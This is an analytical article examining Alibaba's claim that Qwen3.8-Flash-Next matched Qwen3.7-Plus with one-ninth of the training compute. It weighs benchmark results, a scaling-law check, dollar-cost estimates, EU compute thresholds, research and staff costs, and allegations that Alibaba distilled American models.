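| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.29 | 92.95 | +0.34 |
| MMMLU (broad knowledge in several languages) | 84.86 | 84.53 | +0.33 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 90.36 | 90.43 | −0.07 |
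| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.42 | 51.52 | −0.10 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | 78.40 | 78.90 | −0.50 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected version of MMLU) | 90.68 | 91.47 | −0.79 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 72.78 | 74.38 | −1.60 |
| MultiPL-E (eight programming languages) | 79.09 | 81.68 | −2.59 |

Flash-Next beats the older model on eight of the 14 tests and trails it by at most 2.6 points on the other six. Its average score is 76.8, against 76.2 for the older model.

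Some of the leads are too large to be luck, such as the 2.9 points on SuperGPQA, which has more than 26,000 questions. But the way a team runs a test can affect scores more than chance does. The Qwen team also tested Flash-Next on eight of these benchmarks when it compared sparse with full attention. There, the model with sparse attention scored 72.3 on EvalPlus instead of 78.8, and 81.1 on MMMLU instead of 84.9. Its average over the eight was 1.2 points lower than in the other results. The team may have used a different checkpoint or different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

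A 0.6-point lead is therefore too small to show that Flash-Next is better. If the team ran both models the same way, the results support its more modest claim that the two are comparable. The main reason for caution is that Alibaba's February scores for the Qwen3.5 base model, which is the same size as Qwen3.7-Plus, are higher on most of the tests they share.

SWEBench-Pretrain also measures less than its name suggests. In this test, which the Qwen team built, a base model receives a description of a software problem and the relevant code files, then writes a patch. The score is based on how closely the patch's text resembles the real fix, so a patch that fails can score higher than one that works.

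### The finished models

After post-training, Flash-Next is clearly ahead. The model card from Qwen compares the two on 12 language tests and ten tests with images or video. This is a selection:

| Test | Task | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Long programming tasks | 58.7 | 16.5 |
| JobBench | Professional work | 55.7 | 27.6 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Using software tools | 73.5 | 50.6 |
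| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer, tasks fully completed | 19.4 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing problems in real software | 62.5 | 55.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 81.3 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.7 | 90.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 35.9 | 34.7 |
| LVBench | Understanding long videos | 76.6 | 76.2 |
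| CharXiv, without running code | Reading scientific charts | 84.6 | 85.8 |

Qwen3.7-Plus wins only one test in the full comparison, CharXiv, and only when the models can't run code. When they can, Flash-Next leads 90.6 to 85.9.

The large gaps are all in agent tasks, where the model has to take many steps and use tools. On single questions in science, mathematics or programming, Flash-Next leads by only a point or two, roughly as expected from the base models' scores.

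SemiAnalysis points out that Alibaba produced all these scores with its own test setup and chose the rival models. Alibaba also wrote two of the tests, CoWorkBench and RecreationBench, and its lead on RecreationBench is large (49.9 to 30.2). On DeepSWE, the Qwen team ran the models in two agent programs and reported the higher score for each model. That is reasonable if every model was run in both programs, but customers who use another program may see different results.

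#### Outside tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run both models on the same ten tests. Its overall score is called the Intelligence Index. Its *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives Flash-Next 40 points (version 4.3 of the index), and its *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus* gives Qwen3.7-Plus 26.

| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.7-Plus |
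|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (real work tasks, rating) | 1,647 | 886 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects, rating) | 1,587 | 913 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 56% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (command-line work) | 25% | 1% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 (reasoning over long texts) | 80% | 73% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 46% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 16% | 12% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 36% |
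| CritPt (physics research problems) | 11% | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience (reliable knowledge) | −10 | 1 |

These results confirm the pattern in Alibaba's own table, with very large gaps on agent tasks and small ones on Humanity's Last Exam. They can't be compared with Artificial Analysis' newest scores, though, because *All evaluations* lists a later version of the index, 5.0.2, with nine tests.

Qwen3.7-Plus scores higher than Flash-Next on AA-Omniscience, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives none when a model declines to answer. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Flash-Next may have scored lower because it knows fewer facts or because it guesses more often, and the overall score doesn't show which.

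The new model also produced an average of 108,000 tokens per task in these tests, three times as many as Qwen3.7-Plus. Artificial Analysis lists its output at $0.47 per million tokens and the older model's at $1.60, but the new model's average cost per task was slightly higher, at $0.37 against $0.33. The complete set of tests still cost less with Flash-Next, at $363 against $568, perhaps because the average gives the tests different weights. Whether a customer saves money by switching will depend on the kind of work.

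Other outside results are little help in judging whether the cheaper model matches Qwen3.7-Plus. Arena.ai ranks models on agent tasks, and traeai's summary of one of its posts puts Flash-Next seventh among open models and 24th overall, but gives no score for Qwen3.7-Plus. The academic papers *LOCKS* and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* used the downloaded weights, but their subjects were sparse attention and visual puzzles.

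#### The effect of post-training

Results for Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model from the same generation, suggest that much of the gap between the finished models comes from post-training. Its base model trails the base version of Qwen3.7-Plus on 11 of the 14 tests and averages 72.1, about four points less. Yet the finished 27B model beats the finished Qwen3.7-Plus on nine of the 12 language tests in Qwen's table, including DeepSWE, where it scores 42.2 against 16.5. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives it 34 points on the index, eight more than Qwen3.7-Plus.

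A weaker base model overtook Qwen3.7-Plus in this way, so Flash-Next's lead on agent tasks is poor evidence for a better pre-training recipe. Alibaba may just have become much better at training models to work as agents between June and August. The near-tie between the base models is the relevant result for the one-ninth claim.

### The first 276 billion tokens

The most direct evidence on what made the saving possible comes from the production run. The Qwen team compared the first 276 billion tokens of Flash-Next's training with two other runs. All three used the same text in the same order, the same learning-rate schedule and the Muon optimizer.

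| Run | Loss compared with the first run |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 design | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 design with the gated residual | −0.026 |
| Full Flash-Next design | −0.058 |

The full design adds the n-gram table and a refinement of the gated residual, which now also prepares the input to the output layer. Together they lowered the loss by a further 0.032. The team didn't test the two separately, so the table's share of this is uncertain. The total reduction of 0.058 means the model gives the right token a probability about 6% higher on average.

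This comparison is valuable because it holds the data and the optimizer fixed, but that also means the 0.058 doesn't include any gain from Muon or from better training data. The paper doesn't state the sizes of the two comparison models, but they presumably have about as many activated parameters as Flash-Next, since the comparison would otherwise make little sense.

The Qwen team writes that the lower loss leads to significant benchmark gains, and that this enabled Flash-Next to match Qwen3.7-Plus at a ninth of the cost. This claim goes further than the team's evidence. The team cites the table of base-model scores, but those models also differ in size, in the number of training tokens, and perhaps in data. Benchmark scores for the three runs would have tested the claim directly, but the team doesn't give any. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better scores. In the team's own experiments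 with n-gram tables, larger tables kept lowering the loss while most benchmark scores stopped improving.

### A rough check with a scaling law

Is a gain of 0.058 enough to make up for training a much smaller model on much less text? A scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and its training data, gives a rough answer. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the model the team trained with it:

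loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from using a finite model and finite data, and they shrink slowly as *N* and *D* grow.

Alibaba hasn't published the token counts, so this example uses 36 trillion for Qwen3.7-Plus and 12 trillion for Flash-Next.

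| | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 0.135 | 0.066 | 1.891 |
| 6 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 0.192 | 0.089 | 1.972 |
| Increase | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.081 |

With the old design, cutting the computation to about a ninth should therefore raise the loss by about 0.08. The token totals hardly affect this result. With 60 trillion and 20 trillion tokens, the increase would be 0.078.

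The measured gain of 0.058 offsets about 70% of the increase in loss. It almost exactly matches the penalty for the smaller model, which leaves the 0.024 penalty for the shorter training run. Muon offsets some of that. For a model like this, it is probably worth between 1.1 and 1.5 times as many tokens, which the formula converts to a further gain of 0.002 to 0.010. The new batch size and learning rate lowered the loss by 0.007 to 0.008 in the team's tests. The total gain is between 0.068 and 0.075, though the Muon and batch-size gains may overlap.

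So the published improvements are about the right size to explain most of the saving. The remainder, between 0.006 and 0.013, is too small to interpret, because the uncertainties in the calculation are several times larger.

#### How to count the parameters of a sparse model

DeepMind fitted the formula to dense models. A mixture of experts with 6 billion activated parameters normally does better than a dense model with 6 billion, since it has many more parameters to store what it has learned. One rule of thumb takes the geometric mean, the square root of activated times total parameters. The answer depends heavily on which number goes into the formula:

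| Count used | Qwen3.7-Plus | Flash-Next | Expected increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated parameters | 17 billion | 6 billion | 0.081 |
| Geometric mean | 82 billion | 27 billion | 0.059 |
| All parameters in the main network | 397 billion | 125 billion | 0.046 |

By the geometric mean, the measured gain of 0.058 would make up for almost all of the cut in computation, even without Muon. If the total parameter count is the right measure, the new design should have made Flash-Next slightly better than Qwen3.7-Plus. The geometric mean is only a rule of thumb, but activated parameters are probably the most pessimistic choice here.

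The constants are another source of error, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained on different text, with an older tokenizer, a different optimizer and far fewer tokens per parameter. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Training Flash-Next on 12 trillion tokens would amount to 2,000 tokens per activated parameter, about 100 times as many.

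#### Whether the early gain lasted

The calculation also assumes that a gap measured after 276 billion tokens lasted until the end of training. In the example, those tokens are only about 2% of the run.

Two simple ways of projecting the gain forward give very different results. One is to assume that the gap in loss stays at 0.058. The other is to assume that the new design always learns as much as the old one would from some fixed multiple of the text. By the Chinchilla formula, the old design would have needed about 690 billion tokens, 2.5 times as many, to reach the loss that Flash-Next reached after 276 billion. But each extra token lowers the loss less late in training. After 12 trillion tokens, that 2.5-fold advantage would lower the loss by only 0.020, a quarter of the 0.081 to be explained.

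The smaller experiments suggest that the gap lasts, at least for a while. The gated residual lowered the loss by 0.027 in a model trained on 187 tokens per activated parameter, about the same as the 0.026 after 46 tokens per parameter in the production comparison. The n-gram table still lowered the loss by 0.044 after 300 tokens per parameter. If the gains faded quickly, that should have been visible in these longer runs. However, 300 tokens per parameter is far below 2,000, and the experiments used different models and training settings.

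A lead midway through a training run can also disappear when the learning rate falls near the end. The Qwen team saw this in its tests of batch-size warmup, where runs with a warmup sometimes moved ahead but finished slightly behind.

The learning rate may also have favored the new design. The team chose it for Flash-Next, and the run with the Qwen3.5 design was the only one with gradients large enough to trigger clipping. A lower rate might have improved that run and narrowed the gap.

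Despite these doubts, the comparison shows that the new architecture makes a real difference at close to full scale, but not whether it accounts for most of the saving or only a quarter of it.

### The missing experiment on training data

No published run isolates the whole ninefold saving. The run with the Qwen3.5 design comes closest, but it already used Muon and the same data as Flash-Next, and the comparison covers only the first 276 billion tokens.

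The paper also reports no test of changes in training data, which could explain part of the saving. A developer can filter out more of the text that a model learns little from, add more mathematics and code, or use distillation, which means training on text from a stronger model. Any of these could help a model reach the same scores with fewer tokens, whatever its architecture. Alibaba previously said that Qwen3.5 matched a much larger predecessor partly because of stricter filtering.

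Something besides the new architecture may have helped. In the base-model scores, Qwen3.8-27B beats the older model on only three tests, MGSM, BBH and GSM8K, and Flash-Next also beats the older model on all three. If the two Qwen3.8 models were trained on similar data, a change from the older model's data could plausibly explain this. But the 27B model's leads are all under one point, so this is weak evidence.

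Qwen3.8-27B also provides evidence that better data was not the main reason for Flash-Next's success. By the geometric-mean rule, Flash-Next is equivalent to a dense model with 27 billion parameters, the same size as Qwen3.8-27B. Yet Flash-Next beats it by an average of 4.7 points on the base-model tests. If better data were the main reason, the 27B model should have benefited too and scored closer to Flash-Next. This argument would be much stronger if Alibaba had disclosed how many tokens the 27B model trained on and whether the data was the same.

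The new architecture probably contributed the most to the saving, with smaller gains from Muon and its settings and an unknown amount from data. The saving was also easier to achieve because loss falls so slowly as computation grows. Cutting the computation to a ninth raises loss by only about 0.08, so even modest improvements can offset most of the increase.

### What outsiders can check

Flash-Next's activated parameter count is the easiest part of the claim to check. Anyone can download the weights, add up the matrix sizes and count the experts each token uses, which gives a total close to 6 billion. The evidence for Qwen3.7-Plus is Alibaba's stated figure of 17 billion and the published Qwen3.5 model of the same size.

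Outsiders can also test the finished model, as Artificial Analysis has done. Many will use compressed versions, such as the one NVIDIA (2026) released on 31 August with its own accuracy results. Repeating the 14 base-model tests is harder, because the main download contains the model after post-training, and tests on those weights can't reproduce the base model's scores.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of training tokens. The weights don't record it, so outsiders have only Alibaba's word that Flash-Next needed about a third as many as Qwen3.7-Plus. If it actually needed half as many, the cost ratio would be 1/5.7 instead of 1/8.5. A researcher could measure how well each model predicts new text, but this wouldn't settle the token count, because a good result might come from more tokens, better data or a better design.

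Researchers can also learn very little about the training data from the weights. Methods for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular document are unreliable, and they can't reconstruct a mix of trillions of tokens. Hardware time is just as hard to recover, because the same weights could come from a few thousand fast chips or a larger number of slow ones. Only Alibaba's records can show which it used.

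Other laboratories can, however, repeat the smaller experiments with their own data to see whether the gains persist on text that Alibaba didn't choose. One test of the gated residual trained a model with 3 billion activated parameters on 560 billion tokens, which took about 10²² operations. On NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, that is roughly 7,000 GPU-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. Sparse models often run less efficiently, so the real cost could be two or three times higher, which a well-funded university group could still afford.

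### Qwen4

Alibaba presented Flash-Next as a preview of Qwen4, so the Qwen4 models could show whether the saving repeats. The company released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Reports followed on 4 December that it had published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

The smaller model would make the cleaner comparison. Judging by the names, it has the same total and activated parameter counts as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so training should take a similar amount of computation per token for both. Any large difference in training FLOPs would then have to come from the number of tokens. If the new model did as well with a third as many tokens, the saving would be threefold. Flash-Next's saving includes a further factor of almost three because it is smaller than its baseline.

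Anyone who downloads a Qwen4 model can check whether it has the gated residual, the n-gram table and sparse attention, because each adds its own matrices or tables to the weights, but they can't tell from the files how many tokens it was trained on. For a claim like the one about Flash-Next, Alibaba would again have to name a baseline and disclose the token ratio.

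## What the figure leaves out

Alibaba's one-ninth figure compares the number of computing operations in two training runs. It does not measure spending on chips, electricity, data and staff, much of which happens outside the final run.

### From operations to dollars

Converting operations into money takes two steps. Operations divided by the speed a chip actually achieves give GPU-hours, and GPU-hours times a rental price give dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, put both steps in one formula:

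dollars = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it could do in theory. Utilization is the share of that speed used for useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

If Qwen3.7-Plus was trained on a hypothetical 36 trillion tokens and Flash-Next on 12 trillion, their training would have taken about 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²³ operations, respectively. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so Qwen3.7-Plus would have needed about 2.55 million GPU-hours and Flash-Next about 0.3 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $5.1 million and $0.6 million. On 1,000 chips, Qwen3.7-Plus would have trained for 106 days and Flash-Next for 12 and a half.

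The speed in this example is about 40% of the peak speed of NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35%, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly. They assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table varies these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Qwen3.7-Plus | Flash-Next | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization, $2 an hour | $5.1 million | $0.6 million | 1/8.5 |
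| 35% utilization, $1.50 an hour | $4.4 million | $0.5 million | 1/8.5 |
| 25% utilization, $2 an hour | $8.3 million | $1.0 million | 1/8.5 |
| 15% utilization, $3 an hour | $20.6 million | $2.4 million | 1/8.5 |
| 40% and $2, but 60 and 20 trillion tokens | $8.5 million | $1.0 million | 1/8.5 |
| $2, with 35% for the older model and 25% for Flash-Next | $5.9 million | $1.0 million | 1/6.1 |

The dollar amounts vary nearly fivefold, so none of them is an estimate of what Alibaba spent. The ratio changes only in the last row, where chip efficiency differs between the two models.

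### Why the bill may not fall to a ninth

Unequal utilization is likely, because the chips that hold a sparse model's experts constantly exchange data. *Communicate the Change* (2026) counts two rounds of communication per expert layer in every forward pass, or 96 rounds for Flash-Next's 48 layers. A chip with no other work during a round sits idle at the same hourly cost as when it is busy.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) traces the problem to sparse models doing little arithmetic for each token while needing many chips to hold all their parameters. The attention and expert layers also work best with different arrangements of the chips, but a simple setup uses the same arrangement for both.

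*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, also finds that growing communication time lowers training efficiency. In *Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel*, Cui, Jackson and colleagues (2026) designed a sparse layer whose communication traffic stays the same however many experts each token uses. In the best case, a model using it trained 1.61 times as fast as the standard arrangement with equal quality, so about 38% of the standard model's training time was avoidable.

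This penalty applies to both Alibaba models, but it is probably larger for Flash-Next, because that model has about 40% more traffic per operation. If the older model's chips spent 20% of their time waiting for traffic, and waiting time grows in proportion to traffic, Flash-Next would need 8% more GPU-hours per operation. The ratio would then rise from 1/8.5 to 1/7.9. If the older model's chips waited 40% of the time, the ratio would be 1/7.3.

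Other changes could have lowered Flash-Next's training cost. The Qwen team wrote faster software for the Gated DeltaNet layers, used larger batches and lost little or no work to loss spikes. The number format matters even more. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit ones. If Alibaba used 8-bit arithmetic only for Flash-Next and utilization was the same, the new model needed about a thirteenth of the GPU-hours. Alibaba has published nothing that would rule out a ratio of one-sixth or one-thirteenth.

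The rental price of a GPU-hour cancels out of the one-ninth ratio only if both training runs used similar chips at similar rates. Alibaba also runs its own cloud, so its internal cost per GPU-hour may be quite different from what an outside customer pays.

### The EU's compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets rules partly by training compute, measured in operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a language model counts as general-purpose. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. In the illustration, Flash-Next used about four times the lower threshold and one twenty-third of the upper one, while Qwen3.7-Plus used 37% of the upper one. Qwen3.7-Plus would cross the upper threshold at about 98 trillion training tokens and Flash-Next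 at about 278 trillion, so the ninefold saving probably left Alibaba in the same legal category. Developers of models below the upper threshold can skip two documentation duties if the licence counts as free and open-source, but TNW questions whether Flash-Next's does, because Alibaba wants to charge its largest commercial users. The Act's definition of training compute is broader than Alibaba's, as it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

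### Post-training

Alibaba's ratio is based on the token counts of the base models, so it leaves out post-training. One common post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

An operation costs more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training because the model writes its attempts one token at a time, and for each token the chip spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1–10% in their appendix.

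Flash-Next generated an average of 108,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. Generating a reinforcement learning attempt of that length takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, and training on it takes about another 3.9 × 10¹⁵. As a rough example, ten million such attempts would take 5.2 × 10²² operations, or 12% of the illustrated pre-training run. If pre-training ran at 25% utilization and reinforcement learning at 5%, the attempts would add 60% to the cost of pre-training.

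Flash-Next may have no cost advantage at this stage. Qwen3.7-Plus activates 2.8 times as many parameters but generated only about a third as many tokens per task in the same tests, so an attempt by either model takes about the same amount of computation. Attempts during training may be longer or shorter than those in tests of the finished models.

Alibaba has not disclosed the post-training compute for either model. If post-training cost $1 million for each, adding it to the illustrated pre-training costs would bring the totals to $1.6 million for Flash-Next and $6.1 million for Qwen3.7-Plus, so Flash-Next would have cost about a quarter as much. Flash-Next's post-training may well have cost more than the older model's, since the two base models scored about the same but Flash-Next ended up with much higher agent scores.

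### Experiments and failed runs

Before a company starts a final training run, it trains many smaller models to decide how to build the final one. Denain and Wu estimated what share of the total cost goes to this work. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The researchers estimated the number of operations used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars with the formula above, and compared the result with the disclosed spending. They already had a similar estimate for OpenAI.

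| Company | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% |

The final runs include post-training. The remaining 77–90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because they couldn't subtract Hailuo's experiments from the total.

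These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, since researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. The final runs' share would be higher if measured in operations.

If Alibaba's spending followed the same pattern, a final run of $0.6 million would correspond to $2.7 million to $6.3 million of total research computing. This is only a rough guide, because the shares are averages over everything a company trained in a year. Flash-Next is a small model that came out of an unusually large redesign, so the final run's share of its research computing could easily be lower.

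*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* gives both the model size and the number of tokens for 17 of the test runs. The standard formula converts these to operations, which allows a direct estimate of part of the compute used for research.

| Test runs | Operations |
|---|---|
| Five models with 7 billion activated parameters, 419 billion tokens each | 8.8 × 10²² |
| Five models with 0.89 billion activated, 4 trillion tokens each | 1.1 × 10²³ |
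| Seven models with 3 billion activated, 480 or 560 billion tokens each | 6.6 × 10²² |
| Total | 2.6 × 10²³ |

The total is 60% of the illustrated final run, or 36% if Flash-Next trained on 20 trillion tokens. It is a minimum because it leaves out other experiments. To test sparse attention, the team continued a copy of Flash-Next with full attention through the last 200 billion tokens, which took roughly another 3 × 10²² operations. The experiments with n-gram tables involved 17 more models, each trained on 300 tokens per activated parameter. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* does not give their size. They would add 3 × 10²² operations if each had 1 billion activated parameters, or 2.8 × 10²³ if each had 3 billion. The total also excludes the small runs behind the batch-size formula, the stress tests and any experiments the team didn't write up.

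Some ideas were expensive because they failed late. Two of these were leaving out the position encoding and reading only two residual branches, which the team dropped only after it had paid for both pre-training and post-training.

It would be unfair to count these experiments against Flash-Next alone, because Qwen3.7-Plus also required experiments and Alibaba has not published their size. The research may also have been worthwhile. In the illustration, the 17 test runs took about 8% of the operations that Flash-Next saved compared with training a model like Qwen3.7-Plus from scratch, and Alibaba can reuse the results for Qwen4. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of computing power pushes companies towards this kind of research, which tests risky ideas that could save a lot of compute.

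Other organisations also paid for part of the research, including the early work on Muon, multi-branch residual paths and n-gram tables. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns what works from others can skip much of the exploration. Alibaba has published its results, so its competitors can now do the same.

### Data, staff and hardware

Flash-Next's token count does not measure the resources used to obtain and prepare the tokens. Filtering, for example, also takes computation. Running a filter model with 1 billion parameters over 36 trillion tokens, to keep the best third, would take about 7.2 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the illustrated run. Alibaba's ratio would not include those operations.

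Generating synthetic text can add substantially to the cost. If a model with 95 billion activated parameters, the size of Alibaba's largest, generated a tenth of Flash-Next's 12 trillion tokens, it would use 2.3 × 10²³ operations. That is more than half as many as the training run itself, and hardware utilization would probably be lower. A model with 17 billion activated parameters could generate the same amount with 4.1 × 10²² operations. Alibaba has not said how much synthetic text it used or what it paid for licensed data and human labelling.

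Staff may have cost more than the final run. The technical paper lists 36 contributors, ten of them core. If each spent six months on the project at a hypothetical $200,000 a year, their pay would total $3.6 million, six times the illustrative cost of training Flash-Next. This estimate excludes the people who prepared the data, did the post-training and ran the data centres. Staff pay would not have fallen to a ninth just because the model was smaller.

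A rental price spreads the cost of hardware over its working life, but a company that owns its chips has to pay for them up front. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, 1,000 chips cost $30 million. Over four years of constant use, they provide about 35 million GPU-hours, at 86 cents each before electricity and buildings. Flash-Next's 0.3 million GPU-hours would be less than 1% of that total. The run looks cheap because most of the hardware cost is assigned to other work. It would look much more expensive if the chips stood idle afterward.

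### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, moves part of the cost to whoever built the stronger model. The company doing the distilling pays for the answers but not for the research and training that made them possible. A few thousand answers can be useful. A Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on those examples.

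Companies also distil their own models, which is uncontroversial. But if Alibaba trained Flash-Next partly on text from a larger Qwen model, the one-ninth figure would leave out the cost of training that larger model. In the technical paper, "distillation" refers only to the step in which the sparse-attention indexer learns to imitate Flash-Next's own attention layers, which doesn't involve copying another company's model.

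#### The accusations against Alibaba

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that Alibaba used Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models at tasks such as software engineering and customer service. It does not name any version of Qwen.

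The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that they say the company obtained by distillation. The same criticism would apply to any figure based only on a final run, including Alibaba's, if that run used distilled data.

The advisory has weaknesses as evidence. Its section on DeepSeek lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models the company distilled by mid-2025, though neither was available until later that year. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the agencies gave no evidence. They quote a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use.

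Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported more than 151 million for May to July and alleged that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but it competes with Alibaba, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to Alibaba or the data to particular models.

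In the best-documented case, according to Reuters, Alibaba's own researchers described in an April 2025 paper how they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write examples in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the examples and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

#### How much distillation could explain

Reuters reports that US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

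Outsiders have no good way to settle this. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an opinion piece in favour of sanctions, concedes that the gain from a given campaign is hard to measure from outside. The architecture experiments support the "one factor" view for Flash-Next's pre-training, at least. The new design lowered the loss by 0.058 when the training text was kept the same, so distilled data can't explain that drop.

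None of these sources links distillation from American models to Qwen3.8-Flash, and Anthropic's list stops at Qwen 3.7. The alleged campaign ran until July, and Alibaba released Flash-Next on 26 August. Alibaba would therefore have had time to use the material, but that is not evidence that it did.

If Anthropic is right about Qwen 3.7, then Qwen3.7-Plus, the baseline in Alibaba's comparison, also benefited from distillation. The saving would then depend on whether Flash-Next used more distilled data than the baseline did, which nobody has claimed.

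The amounts also suggest that any effect would be larger in post-training than in pre-training. At a hypothetical 2,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would contain about 0.3 trillion tokens, which is only 2.5% of a 12-trillion-token pre-training run but a very large amount for post-training. At a hypothetical $15 per million tokens, they would cost $4.5 million, more than seven times the illustrated cost of training Flash-Next.

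## Reported training costs of other Chinese models

Chinese AI companies rarely publish what a model cost to train, and the figures in circulation measure different things.

| Model | Reported figure | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Under 10% of the GPU-hours of Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | Pre-training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million GPU-hours, $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Final run, with post-training |
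| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours, $294,000 | DeepSeek | Turning V3 into a reasoning model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million | An unnamed source | Not stated |
| MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | MiniMax | Reinforcement learning only |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | One-ninth of the FLOPs of Qwen3.7-Plus | Alibaba | Pre-training |

For most of the 2026 models, the best available comparison is activated parameters times training tokens.

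### Alibaba's claim for Qwen3-Next

Alibaba made a similar claim in September 2025, when it released Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a model that activates 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, training the base model took less than 10% of the GPU-hours used for the older Qwen3-32B, and the new model performed as well or slightly better. The same source later gives the base model's "compute cost" as 9.3% of Qwen3-32B's.

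The 2025 claim was in GPU-hours, which track monetary cost more closely than the FLOPs used in the 2026 claim. The baselines also differ. Qwen3-32B is dense, so the earlier claim mostly measured the benefit of switching from a dense model to a sparse one, which cut activated parameters more than tenfold. Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus are both sparse, and activated parameters fell less than threefold.

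Because Alibaba gave GPU-hours for Qwen3-Next, its claim shows how far hours and operations can diverge. The company trained the model on 15 trillion tokens from Qwen3's 36-trillion-token corpus. If the older models trained on the whole corpus, the standard formula gives these ratios:

| Baseline | Qwen3-Next's operations | Qwen3-Next's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 3.9% | 9.3% |
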